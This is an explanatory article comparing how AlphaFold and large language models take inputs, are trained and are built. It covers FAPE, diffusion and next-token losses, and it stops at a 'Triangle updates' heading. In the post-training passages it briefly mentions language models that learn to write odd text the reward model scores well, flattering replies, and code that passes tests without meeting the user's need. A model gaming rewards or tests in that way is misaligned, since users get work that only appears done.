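# AlphaFold and large language models: how they differ and why both are called AI

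## What each kind of model takes in and gives out

AlphaFold is a family of programs from Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, that predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. The public calls both "artificial intelligence", and the shared name has a technical basis because both are neural networks, programs that engineers train on examples instead of writing out rule by rule. According to Quanta Magazine's glossary *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean*, the term AI now refers mainly to systems of this type, and people often call generative models such as AlphaFold 3 and ChatGPT simply "AIs". However, AlphaFold accepts a description of a molecule and returns a shape, while an LLM accepts nearly anything a person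 can type and returns text.

### Proteins and their shapes

Proteins do most of the chemical work of living cells. Some form muscle, horn or feathers, some act as hormones or antibodies, and many are enzymes, which speed up the reactions that life depends on. Every protein starts as a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which the cell joins in an order set by its DNA. Biologists give each of the twenty common amino acids a letter, so they can write a protein as a string of letters. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024), says these chains contain from tens to several thousand amino acids. An amino acid loses a few atoms when it joins the chain, and biologists call what remains a residue.

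The chain folds. All residues share the same backbone, but each kind has its own side chain, which may be oily, electrically charged, bulky or tiny. In the watery cell, oily side chains tend to pack together on the inside, and opposite charges attract. Weak bonds between backbone atoms wind some stretches into spirals (alpha helices) and hold others side by side in sheets (beta sheets). Most proteins end up with a compact, specific shape that determines what they can do. An enzyme works because it has a pocket that fits one molecule but not others, and many drugs work by blocking such a pocket.

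Christian Anfinsen, an American biochemist, unfolded a protein, let it fold again, and got the same shape every time. In 1961 he concluded that a protein's sequence alone determines its shape, so it should be possible to work out the shape from the sequence. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that there are too many possible shapes to try them all. A chain of only 100 residues could in theory take at least 10^47 shapes. A computer that tested a trillion of them every second would need about 10^35 seconds, and the universe is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Real chains fold in milliseconds, so they clearly do not search at random, but for decades nobody could turn that observation into a reliable way to predict their shapes.

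Biologists therefore had to measure protein structures in the laboratory. In X-ray crystallography, the method behind most known structures, a laboratory produces the protein in quantity, purifies it and crystallises it. It then fires X-rays at the crystal and works out the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. Some proteins crystallise badly or not at all. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which presented AlphaFold 2, put the effort at months to years for a single structure. By then, laboratories had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, but billions of protein sequences were known. DeepMind built AlphaFold to close that gap.

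### Neural networks in outline

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, which borrows the name "neuron" from a loose likeness to the brain, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the inputs. The weights w and the offset b are the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers arrange the neurons in layers, each feeding the next. A large network can have billions or trillions of parameters.

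Training sets these parameters, usually starting from random values. The training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this with more examples, often many millions. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and using the network means running the calculation with them on a new input.

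This procedure isn't specific to words or proteins. A network handles only numbers, so its designers must decide how to turn the input into numbers and the resulting numbers into something useful. Much of the difference between AlphaFold and an LLM lies in those two decisions.

Both kinds of model also build on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer divides its input into small pieces and uses an operation called attention to let each piece draw information from the others, weighted by learned relevance. For example, "it" can draw on "protein" in the sentence "the protein unfolded because it was too hot", and one residue in a protein chain can draw on another a hundred places away. Most LLMs are transformers, while AlphaFold 2 uses forms of attention inside a more specialised design.

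### Ubiquitin through AlphaFold 2

Ubiquitin is a small protein of 76 residues, found in yeast, plants and people. According to RCSB PDB's *Molecule of the Month*, enzymes attach it to proteins that the cell no longer needs, and a string of at least four ubiquitins sends a protein to the proteasome, a barrel-shaped machine that chops proteins up.

To predict ubiquitin's shape, a user gives AlphaFold 2 the sequence: 76 letters that begin MQIFVKTLTG, where M stands for methionine, Q for glutamine and so on. Search programs then comb large databases for related sequences from other organisms and line them up, so that matching positions share a column. The result is a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). Here are residues 17 to 30 of human ubiquitin above the same stretch from yeast:

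```
human   V E P S D T I E N V K A K I
yeast   V E S S D T I D N V K S K I
```

The two proteins differ at three of their 76 positions, all of them in this stretch.

An alignment gives clues to a protein's shape because residues that touch tend to change together. If one carries a positive charge and its partner a negative one, a mutation that reverses the first charge favours a later mutation that reverses the second. The two columns of the alignment then vary together across many species, even when the residues are far apart on the chain. In ubiquitin, the positively charged lysine at position 11 pairs with the negatively charged glutamic acid at position 34.

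Ubiquitin has changed too little in evolution to reveal much this way. More distant relatives help, such as NEDD8, a different protein with a similar fold. Jumper and colleagues tuned their searches to catch as many relatives as possible, accepting some false matches. One of their databases covers 2.2 billion sequences. Accuracy fell substantially when the alignment held fewer than about 30 sequences, but improved only slightly beyond about 100.

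AlphaFold 2 can also take templates as an optional input. These are structures of related proteins from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures. Jumper and colleagues trained five versions of the network, some with templates and some without, and for each protein kept the prediction with the highest confidence score.

Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling high-accuracy protein structure prediction at the proteome scale*, divide the calculation into two stages. The first builds up a table of information about every pair of residues, including which pairs are probably close together in space. The second treats each residue as a separate object and computes the rotation and the shift that put it in its place. For ubiquitin, the quantities that go in and come out are these:

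| Quantity | Form | Size for ubiquitin |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence (in) | Letters | 76 |
| Alignment (in) | Grid of letters | 76 columns, one row per sequence |
| Templates (in, optional) | Atom positions in related proteins | A few structures |
| Structure (out) | Three coordinates for every heavy atom (all but hydrogen) | About 600 atoms, so about 1,800 numbers |
| pLDDT (out) | Confidence from 0 to 100 for each residue | 76 numbers |
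| Predicted aligned error (out) | Expected error for each ordered pair of residues | 76 × 76 = 5,776 numbers |

The atom count comes from the measured structure, which a group of crystallographers published in 1987. The RCSB PDB entry, *Structure of Ubiquitin Refined at 1.8 Angstroms Resolution*, lists 660 atoms, 58 of them in water molecules. The protein is very compact. A helix of three and a half turns packs against a sheet of five strands, with an oily core between them, and only the last four residues are loose. Distances at this scale are measured in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. A good prediction should match the measured structure to within about an ångström, except perhaps in the last four residues.

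The two confidence outputs measure different things. pLDDT estimates how well the predicted local structure around each residue would agree with an experiment. The training page *pLDDT*, from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), puts scores above 90 in the highest accuracy category. Above 70, the backbone is usually right but some side chains may be out of place. A score below 50 can mean that the region has no fixed shape in nature, or that it has one but AlphaFold 2 lacked the information to predict it. In ubiquitin, the compact body should score high and the loose tail lower.

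Predicted aligned error estimates how accurately parts of the protein are placed relative to one another. It is the expected error, in ångströms, in the position of residue X when the predicted and true structures are aligned at residue Y. The grid of these errors adds little for ubiquitin, which is a single compact unit, but it matters more for proteins with several domains, parts that each fold separately. EMBL-EBI's *PAE* gives the example of a human DNA-repair protein, "mediator of DNA damage checkpoint protein 1". Its two domains appear close together in the predicted structure, but the error grid shows that their relative placement is essentially random.

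Ubiquitin illustrates the procedure well but would make a poor test of it, because its structure had been public for three decades when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on PDB structures released up to April 2018. The network needed about 36 seconds on a single graphics processor for a protein of 256 residues, so a chain as short as ubiquitin takes less time, not counting the database searches.

In AlphaFold 1 (Senior, 2020), the network predicted the distances between pairs of residues, and a separate optimisation step then found a structure to fit them. AlphaFold 2 returns atom positions directly. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) presented AlphaFold 3 in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. This version also accepts DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs, and generates the structure of the whole assembly by diffusion, starting from random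 atom positions and removing the noise step by step.

### A question about ubiquitin through a language model

When someone types "What does ubiquitin do?" into a chatbot, a program called the tokeniser cuts the text into tokens. These come from a fixed vocabulary, which the developers draw up before training and which usually has between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand entries. Common words such as "What" and "does" get one token each, while a rarer word such as "ubiquitin" is split into pieces, perhaps "ub", "iqu" and "itin", though the split varies slightly between tokenisers. Each token has a number, and the network receives the list of numbers. The list also includes markers that show where the user's message begins and ends, and often some standing instructions from the developer.

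The network then returns one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is a setting called the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, and about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. A lower temperature therefore concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

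Suppose the software picks "Ub". It adds this to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This time "iqu" is close to certain, and in the run after that, so is "itin". The next token is harder to predict, since "is", "tags" and "marks" could all follow. The software repeats these steps until it picks a special token that ends the reply, which may then read "Ubiquitin marks proteins that the cell no longer needs." In this basic scheme, a reply of 100 tokens takes 100 runs of the network. Each run outputs only a list of probabilities, and the software builds the sentence from the tokens it picks.

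Nothing in this loop checks the reply against a laboratory measurement. Much has been written about ubiquitin, so the probabilities favour a correct answer to a question this basic. For an obscure protein, the same loop can produce an equally fluent but false sentence, called a hallucination. According to Quanta Magazine, there is no foolproof way to prevent hallucinations. The probabilities also can't serve as a confidence score for facts, in the way pLDDT does for predicted structures. A value of 0.9 for the token "marks" is the estimated probability that this token comes next, which can differ from the probability that the statement is true because a true sentence can begin in many ways. An LLM can write that it is unsure, but the same loop generates that remark too.

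### A fixed task and an open one

AlphaFold 2 takes in an amino acid sequence, an alignment of related sequences and sometimes structural templates, and it predicts the positions of the protein's atoms. Its designers built in this one task, and it has no input for a question. Each letter in the sequence stands for an amino acid, so "PLEASE" would be processed as a chain of six residues: proline, leucine, glutamic acid, alanine, serine and glutamic acid. The word "ubiquitin" is not valid input, because U and B are not among the letters for the twenty common amino acids.

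A biologist may want to know what a protein does on its own, but AlphaFold 2's input has no field for that condition. The human protein 4E-BP2, for example, has no settled structure until it binds to a partner, yet AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence the helix it forms once bound. EMBL-EBI points out that the bound structure was in the training set. AlphaFold 3 lets a user include the partner molecule or leave it out, but it still predicts a structure.

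The user of an LLM states the task in the input text, called the prompt. An LLM can reply "seven" when given ubiquitin's sequence and asked how many lysines it contains. If asked, the same LLM can write a program that counts lysines in any protein. If it has access to other software, it can instead write a command that fetches the sequence from a database. The same loop produces all three replies as strings of tokens, using the same parameters, and only the input text differs. The surrounding software recognises the command, carries it out and adds the result to the input text for the next run.

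Because AlphaFold's task is fixed, DeepMind could compute the answers in advance. By September 2026 Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offered more than 260 million predicted structures, so most biologists who want one can look it up without running the network. Nobody could compile such a catalogue for an LLM, because there is no list of everything people might ask.

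Chance plays a part in both kinds of model, and both can hallucinate. AlphaFold 3 starts from random noise and by default returns five structures for a single random starting number. Abramson and colleagues use the word "hallucination" for compact, plausible-looking structure that the model predicts in regions that have none, and they changed the training data to make it rarer.

The word "token" is used for both kinds of model, but it refers to different things. In EMBL-EBI's *How does AlphaFold 3 work?*, a token is one standard residue, one DNA or RNA unit, or a single atom of a small molecule, so a protein of 100 residues with a 20-atom drug attached makes 120 tokens. These tokens are parts of a molecule that the user has already specified, and AlphaFold works out positions for all of them together rather than choosing which token comes next, as a language model does.

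The common description of LLMs as "text completion" fits the first stage of their training, in which the network learns to predict the next token of existing text. But developers then train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. For the original ChatGPT, OpenAI pretrained a model on hundreds of billions of words, then adjusted it with human feedback to hold a conversation.

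The LLMs of 2026 take in images as well as text. The software typically cuts an image into patches and converts them into numbers, which the model processes alongside the text tokens. Besides holding conversations, LLMs work as agents. The model writes a command to open a file, search the web or run a program, receives the result as new input, and may repeat this cycle for hours. An LLM asked to repair software still produces one token at a time, but by the end it may have read dozens of files, changed several and run the tests.

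## What each model is trained to get right

Before training, AlphaFold 2 would scatter ubiquitin's atoms at random, and a language model would produce strings of unrelated tokens. To improve either network, engineers need a formula that measures how wrong its output is as a single number. They call this number the training objective, or loss, and training consists of making it small. AlphaFold 2 and a language model reduce their losses by the same method, but the losses measure different kinds of error.

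### Gradient descent

For every parameter in a network, calculus gives a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step against its slope:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, a network might have one parameter w and the loss (w − 3)². At w = 0, the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step moves w to 0.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w closer to 3. In a real network, nobody knows the best values in advance, but each step follows the same rule.

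Very little in this procedure depends on proteins or words. AlQuraishi Laboratory (2026) publishes the training settings of OpenFold 3, an open reconstruction of AlphaFold 3. The learning rate rises from zero to 0.0018 over the first 1,000 steps and later falls by 5% every 50,000 steps. The software also scales down unusually large gradients so that one odd example cannot change the parameters too much. The rule that converts gradients into parameter updates keeps running averages of recent gradients, with the constants 0.9 and 0.95. OpenAI used the same two constants to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

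### Frame-aligned point error

AlphaFold 2's main loss term compares predicted atom positions with measured ones. A protein has no natural orientation, so rotating a perfect prediction by 90 degrees would change its coordinates but leave its shape exactly right. The comparison therefore has to line up the two structures first.

Structural biologists usually superimpose the whole predicted structure on the whole measured one as closely as possible, then calculate the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) of the atoms. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *AlphaFold*, a lecture for a course at the South Korean university KAIST, explain that this is an awkward training loss because one badly placed domain can dominate the RMSD and hide accurate predictions elsewhere, and because the search for the best superposition complicates the gradient. FoldScape, a model presented in *Predicting protein structures at any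 folding stage from sequence* (2026), includes an RMSD of this kind among its losses, so the gradient problem is manageable, but the problem with misplaced domains is more basic.

DeepMind's answer was frame-aligned point error (FAPE), which lines the structures up many times, once on each residue:

1. Take one residue. Three of its backbone atoms, a nitrogen and two carbons, form a triangle that fixes a position and an orientation in space. This is the residue's local frame.
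2. Shift and rotate the whole predicted structure until this frame coincides with the same residue's frame in the measured structure.
3. Measure how far each predicted atom lies from its true position, and count any distance above 10 Å as 10 Å.
4. Do the same for every other frame, average all the distances, and divide by 10 Å.

As a formula:

FAPE = (1 / 10 Å) · mean over i and j of min(10 Å, ‖Tᵢ⁻¹(xⱼ) − Tᵢ*⁻¹(xⱼ*)‖)

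Here xⱼ is the predicted position of atom j, Tᵢ is the frame of residue i, and Tᵢ⁻¹(xⱼ) is the atom's position relative to that frame. Stars mark the corresponding values from the measured structure.

Suppose that, with the structures lined up on one frame, four atoms have errors of 0.5, 1, 2 and 14 Å. The cap reduces the 14 Å error to 10 Å. The average is (0.5 + 1 + 2 + 10) / 4 = 3.375 Å, and dividing by 10 Å gives 0.3375. Scores range from 0 for a perfect structure to 1 when every atom is at least 10 Å off in every frame. Ahn and Kim's teaching version leaves out the final division, which only changes the scale.

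The cap matters most for proteins with several domains. Suppose two domains of equal size are each predicted perfectly but joined at the wrong angle, so that each lies far from its proper place relative to the other. From any frame, half the atoms are exactly right and the other half reach the cap, so FAPE is 0.5 whether the misplaced half is off by 15 Å or 60 Å. The network still gets full credit for the structure within each domain. The drawback is that the loss has zero slope for a pair beyond the cap, so that pair provides no information about which way to move the atom.

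FAPE is also very sensitive to orientation. If the network tilts one residue by 10 degrees, an atom 30 Å away appears about 5 Å out of place when the predicted and true structures are lined up on that residue. Jumper and colleagues wanted this effect because a residue's orientation largely determines where its side chain points and what it can touch.

Aligning the predicted and true structures on frames also lets FAPE penalize mirror images. Amino acids in proteins have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror-image protein would be a different molecule. Quinn, who writes the blog Quinn's Mind Palace, describes an earlier network whose loss compared only the distances between pairs of atoms. Those distances are identical in a protein and its mirror image, so the loss was the same for both. Under FAPE, the atoms of a mirror-image structure end up on the wrong side of each frame and count as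 errors. Jumper and colleagues name FAPE as the main source of correct handedness in AlphaFold 2.

AlphaFold 2 applies FAPE in two places, according to *FAFE* (2024), which adapts the loss to complexes of immune proteins. One version scores the backbone after every round of refinement, using one central carbon atom per residue. The other scores all the heavy atoms of the finished structure. Jumper and colleagues trained on fragments of 256 residues, so the backbone version compares 256 × 256 = 65,536 distances in each round. Each distance below the cap indicates how to move an atom.

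### The other terms in AlphaFold 2's loss

The total loss is a weighted sum. DP Technology (2021), a Beijing company that built its own version of AlphaFold 2 called Uni-Fold, copied DeepMind's default weights unaltered into its settings file:

| Term | What the network has to get right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| FAPE | Atom positions, half for the backbone and half for all atoms | 1.0 |
| Masked alignment | Hidden letters in the alignment, with 23 options each | 2.0 |
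| Side-chain angles | How each side chain turns about its bonds | 0.5 |
| Distance histogram | The distance between each pair of residues, in 64 ranges | 0.3 |
| Confidence (pLDDT) | The accuracy of its own prediction at each residue, in 50 ranges | 0.01 |
| Resolved atoms | Whether the experiment located each atom | 0.01 |
| Violations | Bonds of plausible length and atoms that do not overlap | 1.0 |

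Jumper and colleagues used the violation term, which discourages physically impossible geometry, only in a second, shorter phase of training. DP Technology set it to zero when training Uni-Fold. The predicted aligned error described in the previous section was added later, with a weight of 0.1.

Several of these terms score the network's predictions over a fixed set of options. For the distance histogram, the network spreads its probability over 64 ranges, most of them about 0.3 Å wide, that together cover every possible distance. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct option. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. This term can still provide a gradient for some pairs of residues whose error FAPE caps.

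You can't tell from the weights how much each term contributes, because the terms have different scales. FAPE can't exceed 1. A network that spread its probability evenly over the 23 letters of the masked alignment would have a cross-entropy of ln 23, or about 3.1, which doubles to 6.3 after weighting. The same calculation for the distance histogram gives 1.2. So most of the total loss early in training can come from guessing hidden letters. *A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design* (2025) nevertheless calls FAPE the primary structural loss, which is fair because FAPE scores the output that biologists use.

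pLDDT is informative because the confidence term trains AlphaFold 2 to estimate its own accuracy. During training, the program compares each predicted structure with the measured one, calculates the real local accuracy at every residue, and scores the network on how well it estimated that accuracy. Jumper and colleagues have the network choose among ranges of accuracy, though Ahn and Kim's lecture describes the term as a squared error.

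### AlphaFold 3 learns to remove noise

AlphaFold 3 replaced FAPE with the task of undoing random changes to a structure. The training program shifts every atom in a measured structure by a random amount, then gives the network the shifted positions and the description of the molecules. The network has to return the original positions. The shifts range from slight to large enough to scramble the structure completely, so the network learns to handle every stage between random atoms and a finished structure.

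To score the output, the program rotates and shifts the measured structure to fit it as closely as possible, then computes a weighted squared error. Abramson and colleagues define it as

L = ⅓ · mean over atoms of w · ‖x − x*‖²

where x is the predicted position of an atom, x* the measured one after alignment, and w a weight. The weight is 1 for protein atoms, 6 for DNA and RNA, and 11 for ligands, the small molecules that bind to proteins. An error of 2 Å therefore adds 4 to the sum for a protein atom but 44 for an atom in a drug. Without the extra weight, a drug of 20 atoms would hardly count beside a protein of several thousand. In a later phase of training, another term keeps the bonds that attach ligands at the right length.

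This objective also affects what the model predicts when a protein has more than one shape. Suppose an atom is at position 0 in seven of ten measured structures and 6 Å away in the other three. If a network has to give a single answer, position 0 has the smallest average distance from the measured positions. FAPE uses plain distances like this, so it favours the most common shape. Minimising the average squared error would instead give 1.8 Å, where the atom isn't found in any of the ten structures.

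AlphaFold 3 avoids this useless average by working in many steps. When the noise is heavy, the atom's current position gives almost no information about its real one, and the best output is close to 1.8 Å. As the noise shrinks, the atom drifts nearer to one of the two real positions, and the best output moves toward that position too. Another run, with different starting noise, may end at the other position. If training has gone perfectly, about seven runs in ten end at 0 Å and three in ten at 6 Å.

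The blog post *Analyzing AlphaFold 3's Diffusion Trajectory* follows this process step by step. Overlapping atoms and broken bonds remain common for most of the run, then largely disappear near the end. Around step 160, the remaining noise becomes small enough that the network mostly makes fine local corrections.

More recent models mix the two approaches. FoldScape, from November 2026, trains mainly on a squared error in atom positions, as AlphaFold 3 does. Early in the denoising, it adds terms for overall shape, such as compactness and the distance between the chain's ends. Late in the denoising, it adds a term for distances between near neighbours along the chain. *PI-Mamba* (2026), which generates new protein backbones, also learns to turn noise into structure but keeps FAPE, with its 10 Å cap, as a supporting term.

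### Next-token prediction

Developers call the first stage of an LLM's training pretraining. The text itself supplies the correct next token at every position, so nobody has to label anything. The loss is the cross-entropy again, averaged over all N tokens:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the network gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, so the mean loss is 1.386. Researchers often convert this loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, or 4 in this example. On average, the network was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

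The penalty depends only on the probability the network gave the true next token, regardless of how it spread the rest. It has no upper limit. A probability of one in a million gives a penalty of 13.8, and smaller probabilities give larger ones. Because the penalty is so large when the network has all but ruled out the true token, training teaches it to leave some probability for unlikely continuations.

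In the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each token's score is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. In the previous section's example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second token is correct, the slopes are 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. Adjusting the scores in the opposite direction to the slopes raises the second score and lowers the other two, the first more than the third. The training program passes these slopes back through the network to adjust every parameter.

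During pretraining, the network predicts the text at each position from the real text before it, even where its own earlier predictions were wrong. One run over a passage can therefore score the predictions at every position at once. But in a conversation, an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything the network writes after it.

This objective is simple, but doing well at it often requires more than grammar. In the sentence "A string of four ubiquitins sends a protein to the …", grammar alone allows thousands of nouns. To give "proteasome" a high probability, the network must have learned something about cell biology. Similarly, predicting the last line of a calculation or the closing chapter of a detective story depends on the steps or events that came before, and training texts contain an enormous number of such cases.

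### Post-training

A model that has only been pretrained may respond to "What does ubiquitin do?" with another exam question, because lists of questions are common in text. Developers change this through post-training, which usually starts with training the model on examples of good replies, using the same cross-entropy loss as before. At this stage the model is still learning to imitate text, but the text is much more carefully selected.

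Training on human preferences goes further. People see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives each reply a score r. Its loss for one comparison is

−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the chosen reply scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 for the human choice and a loss of 0.31. The LLM then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the original model, since the LLM can otherwise learn to write odd text that scores well.

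Training on human preferences can matter more than a model's size. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

For some tasks, a program rather than a person can check the result. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with a known one, or run code against tests. Suppose an LLM writes eight solutions to a problem and two are correct. If the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. In a simplified version of a common method, the strength of each training adjustment is the difference between a solution's reward and this average. Training raises the probability of the tokens in each correct solution with a strength of 0.75 and lowers it for each wrong one with a strength of 0.25.

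In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a pretrained model with automatic checks of the final answer and the format, without worked examples from people. The model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to above 70%. Although nobody scored its reasoning, the model began to write much longer solutions in which it revisited and corrected earlier steps. By 2026 developers were also using checked results to train agents on long tasks, such as repairing a program until its tests pass.

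The claim that an LLM "only predicts text" is close to right about its output, since the model still generates one token at a time after post-training, but it is out of date about what the model has learned to do. After pretraining, a probability of 0.9 is an estimate of how often existing text continues in this way. After post-training, the probability also depends on which tokens led to replies that people preferred or that passed a check, and there may be no existing text that it predicts. OpenAI saw a side effect of this in GPT-4 in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities matched its actual accuracy well, but post-training made the match much worse.

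Neither kind of reward guarantees truth. People sometimes prefer a confident or flattering reply to a correct one, and a program can pass its tests without doing what its user needed. Rewards also carry less information than a measured structure. The check on a maths solution yields one number for perhaps thousands of tokens and doesn't show which ones caused an error. FAPE, by contrast, scores AlphaFold 2 on tens of thousands of distances for one protein fragment.

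### One measured structure, many possible sentences

AlphaFold is trained largely to match measured structures, while an LLM is trained to assign probabilities to possible next words. Crystallographers have measured where ubiquitin's atoms are, and a prediction that matches those positions exactly has a FAPE of 0. A sentence has no single correct continuation. If half of all texts continue "Ubiquitin" with "is", a quarter with "tags" and a quarter with "marks", a network does best by giving exactly these probabilities. Its mean loss is then 1.04, a perplexity of about 2.8, and more training cannot lower it.

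A likely continuation can be false. People often repeat the myth that humans use only ten per cent of their brains, so a network does well at pretraining if it gives "brains" a high probability after "humans use only ten per cent of their".

However, AlphaFold 2's targets are less absolute than the contrast implies. Crystallographers often measure a protein with other molecules attached, which AlphaFold 2's input leaves out. Jumper and colleagues therefore describe their network as trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB. If a protein folds only around a haem group, the iron-containing molecule that gives blood its colour, AlphaFold 2 can predict the folded shape even though its input doesn't include the haem. The prediction is useful, but it is also a guess about what the PDB would contain. The final training run also used an earlier version's predictions as targets,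 so some of the targets weren't measurements.

The masked-alignment term makes AlphaFold 2's training even more like a language model's. BERT, a text model Google introduced in 2018, learns by filling in blanks. Its training program selects 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with blanks, swaps some for random tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. The network then predicts the originals. By default, AlphaFold 2 also selects 15% of the letters in the alignment. It replaces 70% of these with blanks, 10% with random amino acids and 10% with letters drawn according to how common they are in that column, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Both models use a cross-entropy loss for this task.

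In the alignment from the previous section, the program might hide position 24 of human ubiquitin. The yeast sequence has D (aspartic acid) there, and the correct answer is E (glutamic acid), which is chemically similar. Other rows and columns can also help. Residues that touch tend to change together, so one helps predict the other, and a network that learns to fill in the blanks also learns these links. Jumper and colleagues added the term for this reason, instead of programming in a fixed statistic for such pairs. The commentary *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* lists self-supervision, the general name for learning from hidden parts of the data, first among the many techniques DeepMind combined.

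Google first trained BERT to fill in blanks and then adapted it to other tasks, while AlphaFold 2 learned to fill in blanks and predict structures at the same time, from the same examples. People who run AlphaFold 2 normally keep the structure and ignore its guesses at hidden letters. BERT and AlphaFold 2 can use what comes before and after a blank, while most LLMs use only the text before it. Protein language models, which a later section covers, are trained only to make this kind of prediction.

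AlphaFold 3 also resembles an LLM in that it samples from a learned distribution, though it draws whole structures rather than tokens. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn*, Hasyim (2026) studied the distribution learned by Boltz-2, an open model that works much like AlphaFold 3. Because a shape that such a model produces once in a thousand runs takes about a thousand runs to find, Hasyim used a method that samples rare shapes more often and then corrects for the oversampling. Other researchers had recently extended the same basic method to language models.

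Boltz-2 learned some physically reasonable changes of shape, but it favoured states close to the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim interprets this as a mixture of learned physics and memorisation. LLMs favour familiar phrases for a similar reason, since both kinds of model are trained to match existing data. Unlike a sentence on a web page, which may have no evidence behind it, a crystal structure in the PDB is based on measurements of a real molecule, even if the molecule behaves differently in a cell.

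## How the networks are built

Engineers have to choose the calculation that produces a network's output, as well as the loss that measures how wrong that output is. AlphaFold 2's calculation is built around a table of related sequences and a table of residue pairs. An LLM passes a row of tokens through dozens of nearly identical layers. Both designs depend on attention.

### Attention

Inside either network, each element of the input, such as a residue or a token, is a vector, which is a list of numbers. The network multiplies this vector by learned weights to get three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It then compares the query of element i with the key of every element j, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values:

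aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The product q · k multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. The number of entries in each query is d, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing as d increases. If an element has two others to draw on, with scores of 3 and 1, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Most networks run several of these calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own learned weights.

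Attention by itself does not account for the order of its inputs. If two words in a sentence swap places, every word still gets the same output. Designers therefore have to add information about position, and they do this differently in AlphaFold and in large language models.

### AlphaFold 2's two tables

AlphaFold 2 first turns the alignment into a table with one row per sequence and one column per residue. Each cell holds 256 numbers. A second table has a row and a column for every residue, so each cell describes a pair of residues with 128 numbers. Ubiquitin's pair table has 5,776 cells, which hold about 740,000 numbers.

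Without templates, the pair table's cell for residues 11 and 34 initially records only which two amino acids they are and how far apart they lie along the chain. Ahn and Kim explain that the network encodes separations of up to 32 residues exactly and treats all longer ones alike.

The Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks, then refines both tables. The blocks share a layout, but each has its own parameters. In every block, the network carries out these operations:

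1. Row attention: within each sequence, every residue draws on the others. The network adds a term from the pair table to each score, so residues that probably touch can exchange more information.
2. Column attention: each cell draws on the same position in the other sequences.
3. Outer product: the network uses the alignment table to update the pair table.
4. Triangle updates: the network revises each pair using other pairs that share a residue with it.

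Small feed-forward networks also process each cell separately in both tables.

Splitting attention into rows and columns greatly reduces the number of comparisons. An alignment of 500 sequences and 400 residues has 200,000 cells, and comparing each cell with every other would take 40 billion comparisons. Row attention takes 80 million comparisons and column attention takes 100 million.

The outer product detects residues that change together. Suppose the network has encoded the charge at each position as +1 or −1. Residue 11 is positive and residue 34 negative in half the sequences, and the charges are reversed in the other half. Each column averages 0, but the product of the two charges is −1 in every sequence, so it averages −1. For two unrelated columns with the same mix of charges, the product would average close to 0. AlphaFold 2 does this with 32 learned numbers per position, which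 gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 products for each pair of residues. Jumper and colleagues note that earlier work used the operation only once in the network, whereas AlphaFold 2 repeats it in every block, as the alignment table changes.

### Triangle updates

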